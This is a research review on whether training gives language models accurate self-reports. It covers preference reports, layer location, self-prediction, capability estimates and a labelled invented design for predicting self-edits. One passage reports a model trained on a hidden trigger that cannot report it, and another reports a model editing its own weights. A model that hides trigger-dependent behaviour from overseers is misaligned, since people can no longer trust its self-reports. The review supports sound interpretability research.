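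Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to make risky choices only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Gemma learned this almost perfectly, including on new examples, but could not report that its behaviour depended on a trigger. This result is hard to explain if self-reports come from self-observation. Betley and colleagues had more success with this task, so the failure may be specific to the model or the training.

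### Reporting random preferences

A one-word report such as "risky" carries little information, and a general shift in a model's vocabulary might produce it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models something more detailed to report. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100.

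Suppose Macbeth's weights include −80 for ceiling height and +30 for floor area, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. A condo with a ceiling height of 0.9 and an area of 0.8 scores −72 + 24 = −48 on these two attributes. A second condo with a ceiling height of 0.2 and an area of 0.5 scores −16 + 15 = −1, so Macbeth prefers the second condo if the other attributes are equal.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data. They had the models make new choices for each character. They used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained these choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned the preferences well.

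In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models did not state a choice first, so they could not infer the weights from one. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights that explained the models' choices.

| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
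| Random preferences, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row shows that training on choices alone produced, as a by-product, reports that the original models could not have guessed. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting the weights behind their own choices is about 0.80.

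For the third row, each model was trained on correct reports for half of the characters and tested on the other half. The last two rows cover 100 new characters for whom the models had never practised choosing. Each model had to rely on its own assumptions about, for example, which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports also made the models' descriptions of these choices more accurate.

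This transfer may not reflect better self-knowledge. The sign convention in the report task is easy to get wrong. A model that strongly prefers low prices should give price a large negative weight, but it might write "80" to mean that price matters a lot. Training on correct reports would fix this mistake for every character, and the correlations would rise even if the model had learned nothing about its preferences. Comparing the weights without their signs would help to test this. Common sense is also a useful guide to the untrained preferences, so another model might have guessed them almost as well.

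### Reports that lag behind choices

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose internals they could examine at different stages of training. They again trained adapters only on choices. They measured decision performance as the correlation between the intended weights and those that explain a model's choices, and faithfulness as the correlation between the weights that explain its choices and those it reports.

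In Qwen3-32B, the two measures improved at very different times.

| Training steps | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 training steps, the model already chose well on the characters' behalf but could barely describe their preferences. By 3,000 steps, its choices had improved a little and its reports of those preferences had become accurate, although it had never trained on such reports.

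Model size also mattered. Atkinson and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, and all reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest had shown some faithfulness, probably because they used common sense both to choose and to report. Training replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, and faithfulness fell. It began to recover only in the 32-billion model. For reasons nobody has explained, the models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up with negative faithfulness, which means that their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices.

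Atkinson and colleagues chose the training settings for the accurate 32-billion-parameter model from 15 random combinations, partly for how faithful the resulting reports were. Its result therefore shows that accurate reports are possible, but not that they are typical. The team also trained Google's Gemma 4 in two sizes with 15 combinations of settings. Some runs of the larger model produced both good choices and a faithfulness of at least 0.8. In all other runs with good choices, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower. Gemma's reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor, so the delay seen in Qwen is not a general rule.

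These models were trained on the same task, with the same preferences to learn, and made equally good choices whether or not they could report those preferences. The task therefore did not determine whether training would produce a model that could report them, which matters for the idea of inducing self-knowledge through task design.

### Why location in the network matters

A language model's layers run in order, so information that first appears at layer 50 can influence later layers but not layer 40. If the model turns a preference into a number around layer 40, a preference that appears at layer 50 cannot affect the reported number, though it may still affect the choice between option A and option B. The later preference can reach the first layer only through text that the model writes and then reads.

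Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea in two ways. First, they removed the adapter from the 64-layer Qwen3-32B a few layers at a time to see when its choices and reports changed. The changes came five or six layers earlier in the model with accurate reports than in the model with inaccurate ones, so training had moved the preferences to earlier layers between the two checkpoints.

They then directly controlled where the preferences were located. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and when they trained an adapter on all of them, the model's reports were not faithful. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became markedly more faithful, and the model still chose well. To test whether this was an effect of training fewer weights, they also trained only the later layers, and faithfulness was about zero or negative. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers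 changed the location and the reports changed with it. It does not explain why training moved the preferences to earlier layers in the 32-billion-parameter model without this restriction.

Consistent with this, the 32-billion-parameter model's reports were fairly accurate throughout training when Atkinson and colleagues let it reason in writing first, even at the stage when its immediate reports were poor. Writing may have let the model bring information from its later layers back to its early ones, or work through a few hypothetical choices and infer the weights from them. Both explanations are tentative because this was a single run.

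### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

If accurate reports depend on the same stored preference as the choices, a researcher might be able to recognise an accurate report without checking its content. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues froze the two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B and trained small adapters on top of each, with one new character per adapter. They selected 32 matched pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

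They turned each adapter on gradually and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the change in the model's output, once for choices and once for reports. They then compared the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

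The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts of each adapter that mattered most for one task, then testing it on the other task. The accurate adapters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

All the accurate adapters used the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones used the earlier checkpoint, so any other change between the checkpoints could have caused the difference. A further analysis avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, which reported some preferences much better than others. The correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The scores of the two groups of adapters also overlap, so the method cannot yet establish whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Atkinson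 and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated mechanism.

### Predicting a word without practice

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for accurate self-reports as a by-product of training on a much simpler task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions so that the first or second word of its answer was one of 50 random labels. They then asked it "What will my first word likely be?" or the same question about its second word. After fine-tuning, the model was better at answering these questions with the right label, even though it had never seen them in training.

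Naphade and colleagues suggest that a model learns to connect a prompt with its answer and reuses this connection when someone asks about the answer. This could plausibly explain some self-prediction, but it is also a shortcut. The model could answer only with one of the 50 labels, so it would appear to predict its own first word even if it ignored the question about itself and produced the label it associated with the prompt. A better test would attach different labels to the first and second words of the same answer, so that the model had to give the one it was asked for. Researchers could also ask the model what a *different* model's first word would be. If it gave the same label, it would only have been repeating its training.

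### Models that misjudge what they can do

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports that the most heavily trained models do not have much self-knowledge, which suggests that ordinary training does not produce it automatically. The evidence is what Variengien calls "quick experimental results" from December.

He asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that usually supply this information in a chat. They could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or tier. This is a weak test of self-understanding, because nothing a model does depends on its version number, and much of its training text was written before it was named.

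Asking models about their ability is a fairer test. Variengien asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Recent models underestimated their scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates.

He then gave the models access to the web and to coding tools so that they could test themselves before estimating again, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out where its training data ended and concluded that it must have been released after that date. The models relied more on evidence about AI history than on their own test results.

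Variengien points out that these models have practised on millions of very hard tasks and seem to retain no knowledge of having done so. He suggests that their self-models come mainly from descriptions of earlier AI systems in their training data. *Strangers to Themselves* likewise finds that models have a theory of how AI behaves rather than a model of themselves.

The contrast with the fine-tuning experiments may come from what the training examples have in common. When every example in a dataset favours the risky option, training can fit them all by strengthening one concept that the model can already name. Mathematics, programming and research tasks share no such concept. Training on them rewards the model for solving each problem, and a model can get better at that without representing how good it has become.

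### Looking up a fact or monitoring a decision

An alternative explanation for all the positive results is that training stores a fact that the model later looks up, without monitoring the decision itself. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their results.

The preferences in these experiments also belong to fictional characters. A model that has learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings can use this fact to choose his condo and to describe his taste, just as it can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France in many sentences. Neither task requires information about how the model itself makes decisions.

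Models can describe hidden patterns unrelated to themselves, which makes this explanation more likely. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on the distances between real cities and a place called only "City 12345", then asked which city it was. They also trained it on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and asked it to describe the function. With an adapter on every layer, the model learned the training examples but could rarely answer these questions. With an adapter on a single, fairly early layer, it did much better, especially on functions. Wang and colleagues think the smaller adapter avoided memorising the examples. The result resembles what Atkinson and colleagues found when they trained only the early layers of Qwen3-14B. Where a model stores knowledge may affect whether it can put that knowledge into words, even when the knowledge isn't about the model itself.

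Atkinson and colleagues found that in the models with accurate reports, choices and reports partly depend on the same weights. This counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that training separately stores a habit of choosing and a sentence describing it. Separate storage would also make it surprising that a model could choose well for 2,000 steps before it could report.

These findings are all still compatible with the self-report and the behaviour separately drawing on the same stored fact. A thermostat's display and heater, for example, might both read the same stored target temperature. The display is accurate and updates when someone changes the target, unlike a program that prints an outdated version number. But it has no information about the heater, and will still show 20°C if the heater breaks.

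The best models' reports may be like that display. They are accurate, could not have come from common sense, and seem to share a cause with the choices they describe. If a fault in a later layer made the model ignore ceiling height when choosing for Macbeth, a report produced only by looking up his preference would still be −80.

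## Which experiments would show that a task had produced self-understanding?

Accuracy alone can't distinguish self-understanding from looking up a stored fact, so researchers have proposed tests designed to do so. Others have since run some of these tests or similar ones.

### Self-knowledge, introspection and self-location

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Self-Awareness*, the essay about OracleBot, at OpenAI in July 2022. It divides self-awareness into three abilities and proposes a test for each.

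Self-knowledge here means a model's knowledge of facts about itself, such as its architecture and who trained it. The test is a long exam, which a model could pass by recalling descriptions of itself from its training data, as it might recall facts about any other model.

Kokotajlo uses "introspection" to mean that a model gets information about itself directly instead of inferring it. He imagines two similar models, BigBot and OmegaStar, that take a knowledge test and predict which questions each of them will get right. BigBot's predictions are 95% accurate about itself and 90% accurate about OmegaStar, while OmegaStar's are 90% accurate about both. The models learned from almost the same text, so BigBot probably didn't get its extra accuracy by reading about itself.

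*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported a similar experiment the day after he wrote this. It used two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. Each learned to predict which questions A could answer and, separately, which questions B could answer. B was better than A at predicting B, but they were about equally good at predicting A. Kokotajlo questioned his own method because he found it so implausible that only one of the models could introspect.

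But the result doesn't require this. Suppose each model gains 2 points of accuracy when it predicts itself, and B is 2 points better than A at prediction in general. The two models would then tie at predicting A, and B would be 4 points better than A at predicting B.

OracleBot lacks self-location, the ability to act on information about itself. To test for this ability, researchers would add statements to the training data about how different models should complete a certain prompt. For example, model A should complete it with "red" and model B with "blue", while in ordinary text the next word is "green". If model A answers "red" when given the prompt, it may have applied a fact about model A to itself. It could also answer "red" because it had seen that word associated with the prompt, but then it should answer "blue" about as often. Harder versions of the test would identify model A only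 by an indirect description.

### Predicting changes in one's own values

Another proposal, for benchmarks of "stable reflectivity", concerns models that influence their own training, though the proposed experiment itself involves no training. Researchers would write about 300 labelled examples for each of several skills, such as telling one's own values from those of others and predicting how an event might change one's own values. In one example, the model reads a hateful text, and the correct answer is that training on such texts would make the model more likely to cause harm.

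Any well-informed assistant could give this answer about any model, so a model could score well without self-knowledge. A stricter test would be to train a copy of the model on the text, measure how the copy's behaviour changed, and compare the change with the model's prediction.

### A system that asks for help

*SAL* (Thrush, 2019) describes a "self-aware learning" system that had to move a jug of oil from a workbench to a stool in a simulated world. It learned by trial and error which commands to use. Besides commands for picking up and placing objects, it had five that concerned its own problem solving: describing its situation in English, asking a person for advice, remembering an earlier action, forgetting one, and combining two commands into one.

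After solving the problem 40 times, SAL had learned the shortest solution. Its training used 344 pick and place commands, 90 of them from the person's advice. A version without the five extra commands used 41,191 pick and place commands and still chose at random afterwards. Thrush concluded that SAL could not have learned from so little training without self-reference.

However, the comparison also removed the person's help. When SAL described its problem and asked for advice, Thrush replied at random with one of the two steps of the solution, "pick oil jug" or "place oil jug on stool". A fairer comparison would give the second version the same hints without requiring it to describe or remember anything. The finished system also solved the problem without using any of the five commands. In many later tests, it did not seem to have learned to describe its problem before asking for help.

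### Writing instructions for an untrained copy

A model can learn a task without being able to explain it. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to play a small board game without writing down any reasoning. In the game, a piece can capture only when it moves from certain squares. The models learned to play but could not state the rules. Reinforcement learning that let them reason in writing did not help them state the rules, and gpt-oss continued to deny that it knew them.

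Readers who discussed these results suggested teaching a trained model to write a prompt that lets an untrained copy do the task. The score could be the share of the performance gap that the prompt closes. If the untrained copy finds the best move 20% of the time, the trained model 90%, and the copy with the prompt 62%, the share is (62 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 60%.

The most obvious shortcut is for the model to put the answer in the prompt. If it sees the question, it can write "I will output X", and the copy will then output X. Using a single prompt for every question prevents this. The model writing the prompt could also guess the rules. When the researchers trained models to look up two numbers and add them, the models often stated the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training.

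Even a perfect rulebook describes only the game. To test whether a model can describe how it plays, researchers could train it to play with particular bad habits, then ask it for a prompt that makes a copy play with the same habits. A second model that has read a record of the games should also write a prompt, since its prompt might work just as well.

In a related experiment, described in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers froze Gemma 3 4B and trained only the representation of one invented word, using very short answers to requests that contained the word. They then asked the model for synonyms. A correct synonym should also shorten the answers when it replaces the invented word.

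### A student project on self-prediction

York, Sauers and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on five tasks designed to teach self-prediction (*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Self-Prediction*). They did the work for a university course, and the computing cost $44.50.

In one task, the model received a word and had to encode it as five numbers from 0 to 999. It then received only the numbers and had to guess the word. The project found a clear improvement only on this task. The model's score rose by 0.367 on words from training (p < 0.001) and by 0.078 on 358 new words (p = 0.006).

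The gain on new words suggests that the model didn't just memorise a list. But it may have learned a code without learning anything about itself, because training changed both how it wrote the numbers and how it read them. York and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which happened. Giving a different model the same amount of practice at reading the numbers would show whether the code works only for the model that wrote it.

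The model did not improve at other self-prediction tasks or at stating its confidence. The reward for confidence was 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. York and colleagues suggest that this reward gave too weak a signal because the model's confidence was already near 0 or 1. But the signal is strongest for confident mistakes. Lowering c from 1 to 0.9 on a wrong answer adds 0.19 to the reward, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 0.09. Too little training seems a more likely explanation, which York and colleagues also mention.

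In the most ambitious task, the model had to predict how one step of training on a given example would change the probability of its answer to another question. *Technical Implementation*, the project's documentation, explains that the software ran the step on a copy of the model and measured the change. The project's results table has no score for this task. A model could partly succeed by comparing the example with the question, since training on an example about Paris will probably affect answers about Paris in any model.

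### What is known about predicting edits

A system that rewrites itself would benefit from being able to predict what each edit will do. This is harder than predicting its next answer, because the system can start computing that answer with its current weights, but those weights do not compute what it would answer with different ones.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 27B edit its own weights with short programs, without gradient descent. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. In eight sessions with an extra check before submission, it withdrew its edits in five and submitted them in three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. The model also partly repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten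 some weights with noise. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

The model found these edits by testing them. In a session that Fan and colleagues describe in detail, most of its edits made it worse, so it was not good at predicting their effects. It always edited itself or a copy of itself, so the results also don't show whether another model with the same tools would have done equally well.

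General knowledge may be enough to choose well among edits. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could forecast other systems' training runs. In one test, the two runs in each pair differed only in a code change that took effect after the part the models could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the runs correctly in all 36 pairs.

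Even a system's current score can help predict how much it will gain from training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on eight programming libraries, one at a time. The model gained about 10.7 percentage points on libraries where its accuracy had been below 28%, but only 2.7 points on one where it had been 31.1%.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that two models with the same scores can need different amounts of further training to learn the same thing, because of how earlier training assigned rewards. A self-model could therefore represent something specific to its own system that its scores don't show.

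### An experiment on self-edits

The following experiment and its numbers are invented for illustration. It uses two language models, A and B, with 8 billion weights each. They have the same architecture and similar scores but different training histories. Some copies of A learn to predict how edits will affect A, while others learn to predict how the same edits will affect B. Likewise, some copies of B learn to predict the effects on B and others the effects on A. The copies that learn to predict effects on their own model form the self group, and the rest form the matched group.

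The experimenters prepare 4,000 edits of three kinds:

- changes to weights, such as halving the output of one component in layer 20
- short periods of extra training, such as 100 examples of legal questions
- changes to the surrounding code, such as removing a tool for running tests

Some questions describe an edit, give the target's current scores, and ask by how many percentage points a particular score will change. Others list four edits and ask which one to apply. The wording is the same for both groups except for the target's name.

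To measure each edit's actual effect, the experimenters apply it to a fresh copy of the target and compare that copy's answers with an unedited copy's on the same 500 test questions. If an edit switches 10% of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the measured change in accuracy is about √(0.1/500), or 1.4 percentage points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect predictor's correlation with the measured effects would be only about 5/√(5² + 1.4²) = 0.96.

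Before training, the experimenters check that A and B respond differently to the edits. Suppose the measured effects on A and B have a correlation of 0.5. If each effect is the sum of a part common to both models and an independent part, a predictor using only the common part could reach a correlation of at most √0.5 (about 0.71) with either model's effects. If the correlation between A and B were about 0.93, measurement noise could explain all the differences between them, and there would be nothing specific to either model to learn.

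The experimenters train the models on 3,000 of the edits and keep 1,000 for testing. They repeat each of the four combinations of predictor and target five times. They then measure the effects of the test edits on the trained copies in the self group, because learning to predict edits may change how a model responds to them.

### What the results would look like

The main measure is the correlation between predicted and actual effects. If A→B is the correlation when A predicts B, the own-model advantage is:

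((A→A + B→B) − (A→B + B→A)) / 2

This cancels out any general difference in how well the two models predict and in how predictable they are, which solves the problem in the 2022 experiment.

The experimenters score a choice among edits by how many points it falls short of the best edit. If four edits would change the score by +3, +1, −2 and −6 points, choosing the second falls 2 points short, while choosing at random falls 4 short on average. The experimenters then apply the chosen edit, so a system that made good predictions but ignored them, as OracleBot might, would do badly.

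| Measure | If a self-model forms | If models learn only general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for edits to itself | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Correlation for edits to the other model | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average cost of choosing an edit to itself | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Average cost of choosing an edit to the other model | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Untrained questions about itself | Self group improves more | Both groups improve equally, or neither does |
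| Predictions after a surprise change | Move towards the new effects | Stay the same or change unsystematically |

A correlation above 0.71 would not prove that a model had a self-model, because either group could learn facts about its target from the training examples, such as that damage to layer 20 is always serious. An own-model advantage would not prove it either, because each model is more similar to itself than to the other. The experimenters could therefore train A slightly further to make a near copy, then look at edits that affect A and the copy differently. If A's predictions matched the copy's results as well as its own, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage.

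### Questions the model has not practised

After training, the experimenters ask both groups questions of a kind neither group has practised, such as which of two subjects they will do worse in or how long their answer will be. The experimenters choose questions on which A and B behave differently.

Memorised facts about edits would not help with these questions, and the matched group has had as much practice at estimating numbers. If the self group improved more, it would most likely be because it had learned something about itself that was useful beyond the training task. The experimenters would still have to check that its behaviour had not simply become more typical and therefore easier to guess, as happened in *Strangers to Themselves*.

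Earlier results make such transfer seem unlikely. Models that learned to predict their next answer learned almost nothing about their general tendencies, and the student project's one gain did not transfer to other tasks.

### Predicting correctly after a surprise change

The experimenters then change the trained models, for example by disabling a few components, without giving them any information about the change or any new training examples. Suppose that halving the output of a certain component used to lower A's score by 8 points but now lowers it by only 1, because another component has changed. If A relies on stored facts, it will still predict a drop of about 8 points. If its self-model is caused by what it describes, its prediction should move towards 1.

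The change could also disrupt A's predictions at random. The experimenters therefore measure how closely the changes in A's predictions correlate with the changes in the actual effects across many edits. Random disruption would give a correlation of about zero.

In the nearest experiment so far, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026, *Introspective Coupling*) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing a cue from a prompt, such as a hint about the answer, would change its response. The training answers were fixed descriptions of the original model's behaviour. A second loss term kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but it still shifted somewhat. Where the training answers no longer fitted the model's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the second loss term, the predictions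 fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also taught the model to answer nonsense questions, without training it to predict those answers. Its predictions about them were 90.5% accurate, while a version that had not learned the nonsense questions predicted its behaviour only at chance. When the researchers altered activations at different points in the network, the effects on answers and on predictions correlated at 0.89, which suggests that the model used much of the same processing for both.

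This is strong evidence that a model's predictions can follow changes in its behaviour without new training answers. But the model might make these predictions by working out its answer with and without the hint, and that method would not reveal the effect of an edit to its weights.

### Cost and remaining ambiguities

Measuring 4,000 edits to each of two models, with 500 questions per edit, requires 4 million answers. The self group has ten trained copies, and measuring the 1,000 test edits on each copy before and after the surprise change requires another 10 million. At 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, the total is 7 billion tokens. A processor that generates 5,000 tokens a second would need about 16 days, which is within a university laboratory's budget. If the answers required long reasoning and averaged 8,000 tokens, it would need about 260 days. Training the predictors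 and making the edits that involve extra training would take more time.

A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model might have information about what its components do but be unable to connect it with a description such as "layer 20". *Imprint Reader* (2026) shows how difficult it is to interpret changes to weights. It trained a model to describe such changes in words, but even with 100 attempts at each, the model correctly described only 2% of the changes that added knowledge and 16% of those that altered behaviour. The experimenters should therefore report results separately for each kind of edit. If models could predict the effects of extra training but not of changes to individual components, the problem might be how the components were described.

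The result may also depend on the model's size. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the 4- and 9-billion-weight models broke themselves when they edited their own weights, while the 27-billion-weight model improved. A negative result in an 8-billion-weight model would therefore not rule out success in a larger one.

Success after the surprise change would also be ambiguous if the models could reason in writing. They might try a few practice problems, notice that they had become worse at some, and adjust their predictions. This would be a useful self-model, like that of a robot that watches itself on camera, but an outsider could have learned the same thing from the same problems. Repeating the test without written reasoning would show how much the predictions depended on it.
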